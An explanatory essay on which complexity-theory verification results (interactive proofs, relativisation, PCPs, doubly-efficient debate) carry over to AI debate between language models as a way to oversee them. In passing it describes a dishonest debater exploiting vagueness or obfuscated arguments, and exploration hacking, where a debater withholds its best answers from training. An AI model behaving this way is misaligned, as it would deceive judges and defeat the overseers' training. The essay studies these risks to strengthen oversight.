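# Which complexity-theoretic verification results transfer to debate between language models

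## What the theorems promise and what debate between language models is

An interactive proof lets a party with little computing power check the claims of a far more powerful party that it has no reason to trust. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, have studied interactive proofs since 1985. They found that a weak checker can verify answers it could never have worked out alone, even when the stronger party may be lying. AI debate borrows this idea by having two language models argue for rival answers to a question, while a judge who may understand the subject less well than either model picks a winner. The hope is to train models on work that no person can grade directly.

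Debate between language models only loosely matches the setting of the classical theorems. In those theorems, the checker runs a known algorithm, the stronger party has unlimited computing power, and every claim has an exact mathematical form. In a debate between language models, the judge is a person or another model, the debaters have limited computing power, and the argument is in ordinary prose. How much of the mathematics still applies is an open question, and the answer differs from theorem to theorem.

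### Proof by questioning

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, introduce interactive proofs with a taste test. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi, and Arthur wants to check. Marla turns her back while Arthur pours the two drinks into unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them. They do this 50 times. If Marla can't tell the drinks apart, her chance of getting all 50 right is 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Arthur can be convinced even if the drinks taste identical to him, because he only needs to choose at random and remember where he put the Coke.

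Theorists call Marla the prover and Arthur the verifier, and the same method works on mathematical claims. Take two graphs, which are networks of numbered points joined by lines. They are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone who knows such a renumbering can prove that the graphs are isomorphic by writing it down for the verifier to check. Arora and Barak knew of no comparably short proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, but a prover can convince the verifier of this through conversation. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, scrambles its numbering, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled copy could equally have come from either one, so the prover can only guess and is right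 half the time. The chance that a prover making a false claim answers correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

An interactive proof has to meet two requirements:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

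The fractions matter little, because repetition shrinks the error. If the two parties run the whole procedure 101 times with fresh random choices and the verifier goes with the majority, an error rate of one in three falls to about three in ten thousand. The phrase "no prover" in the definition of soundness matters more. It covers liars of any ability, following any strategy, and the verifier needs no theory of what the prover wants. This makes the guarantee attractive to people worried about untrustworthy AI systems.

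The verifier gains from conversation only if it makes random choices. Otherwise, the prover could foresee every question and write out the whole conversation in advance for the verifier to read. Arora and Barak prove that a verifier who makes no random choices can check exactly those claims that a short written certificate could settle.

### Four classes and three theorems

Complexity theorists group problems into classes, four of which come up often in work on debate. The definition of the first depends on polynomial time, which is a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

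- P holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP holds the problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as with the renumbering that shows two graphs to be isomorphic.
- PSPACE holds the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example.
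- NEXP holds the problems where a "yes" answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long, and takes exponential time to check.

Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP. They believe that NP is strictly larger than P, but have not proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called P ≠ NP a conjecture on November 24, 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP.

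Most of the optimism comes from three theorems about these classes. The best known is IP = PSPACE, from 1990. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one prover, a polynomial-time verifier and polynomially many rounds. The theorem implies that an untrusted prover can convince such a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, including problems that may take exponential time to solve. If the verifier made no random choices, these proofs would exist only for problems in NP.

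Adding a second prover helps the verifier if the two provers cannot communicate once questioning starts. Arora and Barak compare this to police interrogating two suspects in separate rooms, who may contradict each other even if they agreed on a story beforehand. With two separated provers, the verifier can check every problem in NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP. The provers need not be opponents in this theorem. They may be cooperating on a lie, which the verifier can expose because they are separated. In AI debate, the two sides hear each other, and the judge relies on their rivalry instead.

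The third theorem returns to NP and concerns how much of a certificate the verifier has to read. Normally the verifier must read all of it, since one wrong line can invalidate a proof. The PCP theorem (for probabilistically checkable proof) shows that the verifier can instead read a few randomly chosen places, if the prover first rewrites the certificate in a redundant code that spreads any error widely. A correct certificate always passes. Any certificate for a false claim fails with probability at least 1/2, and c repetitions cut the chance of an undetected error to at most 2⁻ᶜ. In a later chapter of *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak give the number of bits to read as a constant, "as low as 3", which does not grow with the length of the certificate. They also note that any formal mathematical proof can therefore be rewritten so that a reader can check it by looking at a few random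 symbols.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, pointed out that much AI training already follows the pattern of P and NP. For some tasks, a person can show a model what to do, and the model learns by imitation. For others, such as a robot's backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognize a good result, so grading the model's attempts is enough to train it. For still other tasks, a person cannot grade the result either, because a flaw in it would be too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaw. But that criticism might also contain a flaw, which someone would then have to point out, and continuing this way leads to a debate.

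In debate, two models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's reward is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. The two debaters may be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

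Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The full case for either place is part of a huge branching tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge hears only one path through it. If both debaters play well, the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which of them is better.

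When the question is mathematical, the evidence becomes proof. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion). Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again points to a wrong count, and after 40 halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test, and an opponent who knows the true counts can always expose a false total.

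Debate has no such guarantee on ordinary questions. There it depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider whether this is true in any particular setting an empirical question.

### Human judgment as an oracle

To prove anything about debates like the holiday one, theorists need a mathematical stand-in for the human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. The paper models the debaters as provers and the plain-language instructions as a program that can consult the oracle whenever a step requires a human opinion.

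*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan: search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, then run a specified statistical analysis. The plan is the program and the scientific literature is its input. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires human judgment, so that step calls the oracle. If the search finds 400 studies and each needs three such judgments, a person checking a model's work directly would have to make 1,200 judgments.

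In the simplest debate protocol for this setting, one model carries out the plan and writes down every step, including its prediction of what a human expert would say at each call to the oracle. The other model points to one step it says is wrong, and the human checks only that step. One judgment can then replace the 1,200, as long as the second model can find a mistake when there is one.

When a debater consults the oracle, it only predicts human opinion from what it learned in training, which takes no human time. When the verifier consults the oracle, somebody has to ask a real person, so the aim of the theorems is to limit the number of queries the verifier makes. If the researcher also asks the language model to devise the plan, the plan and its justification correspond to the certificate in NP, and the oracle program checks them.

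Soundness also means something different in debate. Arthur could catch a bluffing Marla without help, whereas a false claim in a debate loses because an honest opponent attacks it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that whichever side is right has a strategy that wins with probability above one half against every opposing strategy. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write that this would require real models to have proper incentives to debate and equal abilities, and one of the two to be truthful, which they doubt is realistic.

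### When a theorem transfers

"Transfer" can mean anything from a helpful analogy to a guarantee. In the stricter sense, a theorem transfers to debate between language models if it meets five conditions.

1. The result survives an oracle judge. It has to remain true when every party can consult a black box; theorists then say that it relativises. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem both fail here, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, because their proofs need to see inside the computation that they verify.

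2. The honest side can afford its strategy. In the prime-counting debate Alice has to know the true counts, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n bits. That is about a million steps for 40 bits and hopeless for 400. The problem is common: Arora and Barak remark that in many known interactive proofs the prover has to do harder computations than deciding whether the claim is true. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest prover needs little more work than solving the problem takes, and the verifier far less.

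3. The result tolerates errors by the judge. Repetition removes errors that are independent of one another, like bad luck with a coin. Human errors often are not. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes human biases as highly correlated across time and across judges, so a hundred judges may all fall for the same bad argument.

4. The rounds and the reading are affordable. "Polynomial" is a generous standard. A protocol that takes n² rounds counts as efficient in theory, and for a document of 1,000 words it could mean a million exchanges. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) therefore treats the number of bits that the judge reads as a cost in its own right.

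5. Training or prompting leads models to play the strategy. A theorem may establish that a winning honest strategy exists, but the model still has to find it and stick to it. AISI lists one way in which this could go wrong, exploration hacking, where a debater withholds its best answers so that training never gets the chance to reinforce them. Whether models play as the theorems assume is something that only experiments with actual models can show.

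### Four views

Researchers disagree about which of these conditions is hardest to meet, and some have contributed to more than one side of the argument.

On one view, competition between the debaters is the part of the theory that carries over, because two opposed provers can help an oracle judge in ways a single prover cannot. The best-known advocate of this view is Geoffrey Irving. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence.

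Chen and colleagues answer that one prover is enough if either a small fraction of wrong oracle answers cannot change the result or the oracle has a simple algebraic structure.

Others think the debaters' own limits determine whether the theorems transfer, because Brown-Cohen and Irving describe false arguments in which both debaters can know there is a flaw but neither can find it with a feasible amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a new protocol designed to overcome this problem.

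On the most sceptical view, the theorems settle only a small part of the case for debate. Irving and colleagues called their own complexity results "analogies only", and AISI, citing *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), judges every debate protocol so far insufficient in at least some way.

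## The view that competition between debaters is what carries over

A verifier who cannot follow a whole argument must narrow it to a point small enough to check. An interactive proof with one prover uses algebra to do this, while a debate uses an opponent. Irving, Brown-Cohen and their co-authors argue that this difference determines which theorems carry over to a human judge, because nobody can do algebra on a human opinion, but an opponent can dispute a prediction of what that opinion would be.

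In their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of an opponent narrowing a dispute. One model has written a change to a large program, and another model reviewing it disagrees with the first about a software library the change relies on. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version than the one documented. A human can settle the point by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

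### Checking a sum at a random point

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the algebraic method in 1989, and Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE. A small counting problem can show how it works.

Suppose a medicine's leaflet can include a warning about driving, a warning about alcohol, both or neither. Let x be 1 if the driving warning is included and 0 if it isn't, and let y be the same for the alcohol warning. The law requires at least one warning, so a version complies when "x OR y" is true. Checking all four versions shows that three comply. But a leaflet with 50 optional sentences has 2⁵⁰ versions, about a quadrillion, and a verifier who cannot check them all needs a prover's help.

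The two parties begin by turning the logic into arithmetic. AND becomes multiplication, NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. The arithmetic agrees with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but it is also defined for other values, such as 37. Both parties work modulo a prime, here 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. These remainders form a finite field.

The prover claims that the formula's values over the four versions add up to 3. The check then runs as follows.

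1. The prover adds up the formula over both values of y and sends the result, which is x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in for x. The result is 38, so the prover must now show that the formula with x = 37 adds up to 38 over the two values of y.
3. The prover sends the formula with x = 37, which is 37 − 36y. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 37 and 1, and confirms the 38.
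4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, for y. The prover's expression gives −143, or 59 modulo 101. The verifier works out x + y − xy at x = 37 and y = 5 without help, also gets 59, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that four versions comply. The honest expression, x + 1, would fail the check in step 1, so the prover must send another, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at x = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover must then defend another false number, here 75 instead of 38. The same thing happens in step 3. The prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/101, and the verifier can make this as small as it likes by using a larger prime.

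Problems in PSPACE also contain phrases like "for every y" and "there is an x". The full protocol turns "for every" into a product and "there is" into the arithmetic form of OR, and adds a step to keep the polynomials simple. It also ends with the verifier evaluating the formula at a random point of the field.

### The question nobody can put to a person

Suppose the leaflet must also be clear to a typical reader. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the reader calls the version given by x and y clear, and 0 otherwise. The formula becomes (x OR y) AND J(x, y), and in the last step the verifier must work out J(37, 5). A reader can settle J(1, 0) by saying whether the leaflet with only the driving warning is clear. But no leaflet corresponds to x = 37 and y = 5, so a reader can't supply J(37, 5).

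The verifier could assign a value to J(37, 5) by using the only polynomial that is linear in each of x and y and agrees with the reader on all four real leaflets. If the reader objects only to the version with both warnings, the polynomial is 1 − xy, and J(37, 5) is 18 modulo 101. But the verifier needs all four of the reader's answers to find this polynomial, and with 50 optional sentences it would need about a quadrillion. A strong prover could predict the answers and compute the value, but the verifier would then have to trust the prover.

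Fortnow argues in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that IP = PSPACE does not relativise because of this reliance on algebra. As evidence, Fortnow proves that the equation holds for oracles that also give the polynomial's values at inputs other than 0 and 1. *Affine Relativization* reports that MIP = NEXP holds for such oracles only if the length of queries to them is limited. Chen and colleagues' case for a single prover relies partly on the hope that some judges have this kind of algebraic structure.

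### Why a lone prover fails with a random oracle

No other proof that IP equals PSPACE could work with every judge either. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that, with probability 1, IP is smaller than PSPACE relative to an oracle whose answer to each possible question is fixed in advance by a coin toss.

The leaflets can illustrate their argument. The problem is to determine whether the number of versions the judge would call clear, out of 2⁵⁰, is odd or even. A computation with plenty of time and little memory can solve it by going through the versions one by one, storing only its current position and whether the count so far is odd. The problem is therefore in PSPACE relative to the judge.

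Suppose a verifier has a protocol for this problem with one prover, and time to ask the judge about 10,000 of the quadrillion versions. Suppose also that the count is odd and the prover convinces the verifier with probability above 2/3. There must be some version that the verifier has only around a one in a hundred billion chance of asking about. If the judge's opinion of that version changes, the count becomes even and the prover's claim is false. But if the prover keeps the same strategy, the verifier sees the same conversation as before in all but a tiny fraction of runs, so it still accepts about two thirds of the time, while soundness allows at most one third.

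Chang and colleagues show that, for questions of any given length, a verifier can be right for at most two thirds of random oracles. Over ten suitably spaced lengths, the proportion falls to under 2%, and over all lengths to zero. The result extends to two separated provers, so MIP = NEXP also fails. Fortnow proved that the PCP theorem fails too for some oracles.

A lone prover fails even on some claims that a single counterexample would refute. In another construction, Chang and colleagues choose 2ⁿᐟ² separate blocks of n/2 questions each from the 2ⁿ possible questions of length n. The claim is that no block has "yes" as the answer to all its questions. Relative to almost every oracle, a prover that can reliably convince a verifier of such claims when they are true can also convince it of false ones.

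Both problems become easy when there is an opponent. If there is a block of "yes" answers, the opponent names it and the verifier asks n/2 questions. In the leaflet problem, Alice and Bob can repeatedly halve the range, as they did when counting primes. After 50 halvings they disagree about one leaflet, and the judge reads it.

The random-oracle result does not prove that one prover can never be enough with a human judge. A random oracle's answers to different questions are independent, but a reader who finds one leaflet clear will probably say the same of another that differs by a comma. Fortnow also warns against concluding more from a random oracle than from any other single oracle where a theorem fails. The result does show that a one-prover protocol for all of PSPACE must rely on some property of the judge beyond the ability to answer questions.

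### Quantifiers as moves

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE makes no such assumption. Consider the statement that there is a choice about the driving warning such that, for every choice about the alcohol warning, the leaflet has at least one warning and the reader finds it clear. In symbols:

∃x ∀y [(x OR y) AND J(x, y)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice says the statement is true and chooses x, while Bob says it is false and chooses y. Suppose again that the reader objects only to the version with both warnings. If Alice leaves out the driving warning, Bob leaves out the alcohol warning, so the leaflet has neither. If Alice includes the driving warning, Bob adds the alcohol warning, and the judge reads the leaflet and calls it unclear. Bob wins either way, as he should because the statement is false, and the judge only has to read an actual leaflet.

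Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with polynomially many alternating quantifiers. Fortnow notes that this remains true when the formula contains calls to an oracle, and that the translation does not need to consult the oracle. Alice makes a move for each ∃ and Bob for each ∀. If the statement is true, Alice always has a move that keeps the rest true, whatever Bob has done, so the judge finds the formula satisfied. If it is false, Bob always has a move that keeps it false. Debate can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE.

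Debate also cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE. A computation with polynomial memory can work out who wins a debate by trying every line of play in turn. It keeps only the current line in memory and queries the oracle for the verdict at the end of each. Neither half of the proof depends on how the oracle works, so debate equals PSPACE relative to every oracle.

Fortnow points out that the equation fails if questions to the oracle do not count towards a computation's memory, because a computation with little memory could then ask exponentially long questions. Requiring them to count is harmless for a human judge, since nobody can answer a question too long to read.

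In 2018, Irving and colleagues gave the version of this theorem without an oracle, with an efficient algorithm as the judge. They also showed that a two-turn debate reaches the class Σ₂P, whose problems have the form ∃x ∀y, and that each further turn adds a quantifier. Only debates whose length grows with the question reach all of PSPACE.

Competition alone does not guarantee that a result relativises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a 1997 result by Feige and Kilian in which two opposed provers convince a verifier of claims in PSPACE in fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs need. Its proof does not relativise because it uses the same kind of algebra as the proof of IP = PSPACE. The quantifier proof relativises because the opponent entirely replaces that algebra.

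### Cross-examination

A debater can sometimes avoid refutation by being vague. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics puzzles. One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air in it. The displacement increases under only one of these readings, and an increase would guarantee a spill only under the other. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the other debater could switch to the reading that made that step true.

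To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The honest debater asks the copy whether the displacement includes the air, and then attacks whichever part of the argument the answer makes false. The copy has no information about which part that will be, so it cannot choose the convenient reading.

This is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the same model the question with the later messages removed from its context.

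In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where the certificate may be exponentially long. Suppose a short program describes, clause by clause, a formula with 2⁵⁰ variables, and Alice claims that some true-or-false assignment satisfies every clause. The assignment is too long to show the verifier in full, so Bob names a clause that it violates, and the verifier asks a separate fresh copy of Alice for the value of each variable in that clause.

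A copy of Alice that is asked only for the value of variable 7,204 has no information about which clause is in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer. In effect, Alice is committed to a complete assignment without writing it down. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, hers must violate some clause, and Bob can name it. If she answers at random, Bob can ask several copies the same question and show the verifier a contradiction. If a clause contains a human judgment, the verifier asks the judge about it, so this argument relativises too.

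The table compares the two kinds of result. It includes a still larger class, RE, which contains the problems for which some program will eventually confirm every "yes" answer, with no limit on how long that takes.

| Class to reach | Without an oracle | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers with cross-examination |
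| RE | Two provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

The last row is only of theoretical interest, since no real computer has unlimited memory. In the NEXP row, the protocol without an oracle works even if both provers lie together, but cross-examination works only if one prover tries to beat the other and plays well.

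Barnes and colleagues also doubt that training under cross-examination would be stable. A dishonest debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, but the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move without a secret way to agree on it. They suspect the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing its own. If so, we could not use the proof that honesty wins under perfect play to predict where training ends up.

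### Irving's rule of thumb

In June 2025, Irving drew the general lesson from these comparisons that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. People can ask a human judge questions, but they cannot write the judge down as a formula, let alone evaluate that formula at a point of a finite field.

Irving offered this as a heuristic, partly because "non-relativising result" has no exact definition. There may be useful exceptions, and Irving would welcome one, since techniques that do not relativise are often more powerful. The heuristic covers only the messy case where a human or something similar judges the debate. When a precise algorithm can check the answer, the algebraic theorems can still be used.

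Passing the test is also not enough, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits but not the limits of the machines, which may themselves be unable to tell whether an argument is sound.

The heuristic is most convincing as a warning about proofs. If a proof needs the judge's value at x = 37, it cannot support a debate with a human judge. The heuristic is less convincing as a claim about what is possible, because real judges have regularities that a random oracle lacks, and nobody has ruled out a protocol that exploits them.

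### Debates that an honest model can afford

In all these theorems the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) says that debate "reaches" a class if the winning answer is correct under optimal play, even though the human may be unable to confirm it. A commenter on the essay objected that perfect debaters would solve problems outside P, which physical machines cannot do. If so, nobody can build perfect debaters, and an argument that assumes them does not show that real debaters are safe. The objection assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE, as nearly all theorists believe.

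Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023 in response to this problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that, unlike the 2018 model, it requires the honest debater's strategy to be efficient. The honest debater has to win even though the dishonest one still has unlimited time. Irving and colleagues had hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than refuting a lie, and doubly-efficient debate makes this a condition that a protocol has to meet.

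The simplest theorems assume a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question, though the paper extends them to judges whose answers vary at random. Suppose answering a question takes T steps of computation, some of which call for a human judgment. With cross-examination, the protocol works as in the caffeine example. Alice writes out all T steps, including her predictions of the judge's answers, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. He also names the earlier entries it depends on, so the verifier can redo that step without reading anything else.

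If Alice's answer is correct, she can write the true record, and every step will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step in her record does not follow from the entries it depends on, because a record without such a step would end in the right answer. Bob finds the bad step by running the computation himself and comparing his record with hers.

The paper gives running times up to constant factors. Each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, where the logarithm accounts for tracking positions in the record. The verifier needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the judge, and the judge answers at most one question. Suppose checking a contract takes a million steps, including 5,000 judgments about whether a passage means what the client intended. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so each honest debater does around 20 million units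 of work, and a lawyer rules on one passage. *Debate is efficient with your time* applies the idea recursively, with Alice simulating the verifier's own computation and Bob pointing to an alleged error in that simulation.

The protocol in Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 paper does not use cross-examination. It covers any computation that takes T steps and S units of memory. Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint, and Bob says whether the first or the second half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, which the verifier checks, asking the judge a question if the step requires it. The honest debaters again need time proportional to T log T. The verifier's time is proportional to S log T, because it reads one snapshot of the memory per round. For a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the verifier reads about 20,000 bits over 20 rounds.

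Chang and colleagues had used almost the same procedure with a single prover, so comparing the two shows what the opponent contributes. In their version, the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. In a computation of a million steps with one false step, 20 coin tosses lead to the false step about once in a million attempts, while Bob finds it every time because he knows where it is.

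Single provers can do much better than a coin flip when there is no oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum in which the verifier's time grows roughly with the square of the memory the computation uses. In their own debate protocol, the verifier's time grows in proportion to that memory, and in 2023 it was an open question whether a single prover could match this. The single-prover protocol also relies on the PCP theorem, so it does not work with a human judge.

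The method extends to problems where a model has to come up with a solution, such as a plan or a draft contract, as well as follow instructions. Alice proposes the solution and writes out every step of checking it, and Bob attacks one step. The resources required are about the same, but the theorem's bounds exclude the work of finding the solution. A bad solution loses to an honest Bob. But if Alice fails to find a good solution, she cannot win, even if she is right that one exists.

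People answer the verifier's questions only during training. In use, the two models still debate, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. The theorem supports this arrangement by showing that, in the game the models train on, the side with the correct answer can always get the higher expected reward. It does not show that the models will learn a strategy that does so.

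### The price of the guarantee

To get this guarantee, Alice has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The judge reads only a small part of it, but the theorems apply only where a sufficiently patient human could read and verify all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a very powerful system might solve a problem in polynomial time without leaving a record that a person could check. Their protocols do not cover that case. The 2018 debates allowed exponentially long arguments because nobody had to write them out, but the honest debater needed unlimited computing power.

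The theorems also require Alice to predict the judge very accurately. Suppose each of her 5,000 predictions about the contract has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The chance that all are right is then below 1%. Bob needs only one wrong prediction to win, even if it makes no difference to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can make these predictions, and leave open whether an approximate version of the oracle would be enough for the debaters.

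They also ask whether some intermediate model could keep the honest strategy computationally feasible without requiring a complete record that humans can check. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol addresses this problem, but its debaters no longer answer each other with counterarguments, which earlier protocols relied on. AISI lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination, without losing the protection against obfuscated arguments, as an open problem.

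## Why a probabilistically checkable proof can be spot-checked and ordinary prose cannot

In the contract debate, the lawyer rules on only one passage because Bob has said where to look. Without Bob, the lawyer would have to pick passages at random. Suppose a prose argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and a judge reads 10 at random. The judge has a 5% chance of finding the false step, and would have to read 100 steps for an even chance. Real arguments often have similarly few errors. Experts who reviewed 137 written proofs for *LeanSide* (2026) found at least one wrong step in 57 of them, and a faulty proof often had only one or a few.

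The verifier in the PCP theorem can check a proof by reading a few random places only because the prover has first rewritten the proof in a redundant code.

### Spreading an error over half the places

Wu's *PCP (i)*, lecture notes for a course at Penn State, builds a simple PCP from the Hadamard code. The code replaces a three-bit certificate, such as 101, with a table of sums modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0), one for every possible selection of the certificate's bits. Three more bits describe each selection. For example, 011 means "add the second and third bits", which here gives 0 + 1 = 1.

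| Selection | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code for 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code for 101 with one entry changed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The certificates 101 and 100 differ in one bit, but their codes differ in four of their eight places. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta's *NP ⊆ PCP(poly(n), O(1))* prove that the codes of any two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half their places. This is because, for any bit where the strings differ, the selections form pairs that are identical except for whether they include that bit. In each pair, exactly one selection gives different sums for the two strings.

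A dishonest prover might send a table that is not the code of anything, like the last row above. The verifier checks for this with the linearity test. It picks two selections at random, adds them bit by bit, and checks that their two entries add up to the entry for the combined selection. For example, 011 and 110 combine to give 101. In the first row, their entries are 1 and 1, which add up to 0, and the entry for 101 is also 0. In the last row, the prover has changed the entry for 110 to 0. The two entries now add up to 1, so the table fails the test. Of the 64 pairs of selections the verifier might pick, 18 expose the change.

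The next lecture, Wu's *Probabilistically checkable proofs (II)*, proves that a table that passes this test 99% of the time must agree with some genuine code in at least 99% of its places. The verifier can also work around the remaining wrong entries. To find the correct entry for 110, it picks a random selection, combines it with 110, reads the entries for the random selection and the combined one, and adds them. In the last row of the table, this gives the right value, 1, for six of the eight possible choices, even though the entry for 110 is wrong.

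### Checking the claim itself

A false certificate can have a perfectly good code, so the verifier also has to test what the certificate claims. Wu's construction expresses the claim as a set of quadratic equations modulo 2, which is possible for every problem in NP. Suppose the prover claims that these three equations have a solution:

x₁x₃ = 1

x₁ + x₂ = 1

x₂ + x₃ = 0

The equations have no solution, because the first requires x₁ and x₃ to be 1, the second then requires x₂ to be 0, and the third requires x₂ to be 1. The prover can still send the code for 101, which satisfies the first two equations, together with a second table that encodes the nine products of pairs of bits, such as x₁x₃. The prover must fix both tables before the verifier makes its random choices. The verifier then runs three tests.

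1. It applies the linearity test to both tables.
2. It checks that the tables match. It picks two selections, multiplies their entries in the first table, and compares the result with the entry for the corresponding sum of products in the second. If the second table encodes anything other than the right products, this test fails at least a quarter of the time.
3. It tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the equations that came up heads, and checks the resulting single equation by reading one entry from each table.

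Suppose the first and third equations come up heads. Their sum is x₁x₃ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The second table gives 1 for x₁x₃, and the first table's entry for 011 gives 1 for x₂ + x₃. These add up to 0 instead of 1, so the verifier rejects the proof. It does so whenever the third equation comes up heads, which is half the time. If a certificate violates several equations, the chance of rejection is still exactly one half, because the sum is wrong whenever the coins select an odd number of the violated equations.

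Suppose there are 200 equations and the certificate violates one. A verifier that checks 10 of them at random will find the violation 5% of the time, as with the prose argument. If it instead adds up a random selection of the equations, it detects the violation half the time, and it still reads only two entries because the tables already contain every possible sum. If the tables are genuine codes that match, ten repetitions of this test will miss the violation less than 0.1% of the time.

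The tables are impractically long. For a 200-bit certificate, the second has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. The full PCP theorem uses more compact codes, and its proofs are only polynomially long.

### Sampling, pointing and encoding

A judge therefore has three different ways to avoid reading the whole of a long argument.

| Method | What the judge reads | Chance of exposing one false step in 200 | What it requires |
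|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at random | 10 steps | 5% | Nothing further |
| An opponent points to a step | 1 step | 100% if the opponent knows where the error is | An able opponent who wants to win |
| Checking an encoded proof | A few bits per test | About 50% per round of tests, if the tables are sound | An exact formula for what makes a step valid |

The PCP verifier can catch a false claim even if nobody knows where the mistake is. In a debate, if Bob can't find the mistake, he can do no better than pick steps at random.

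### Could prose be encoded?

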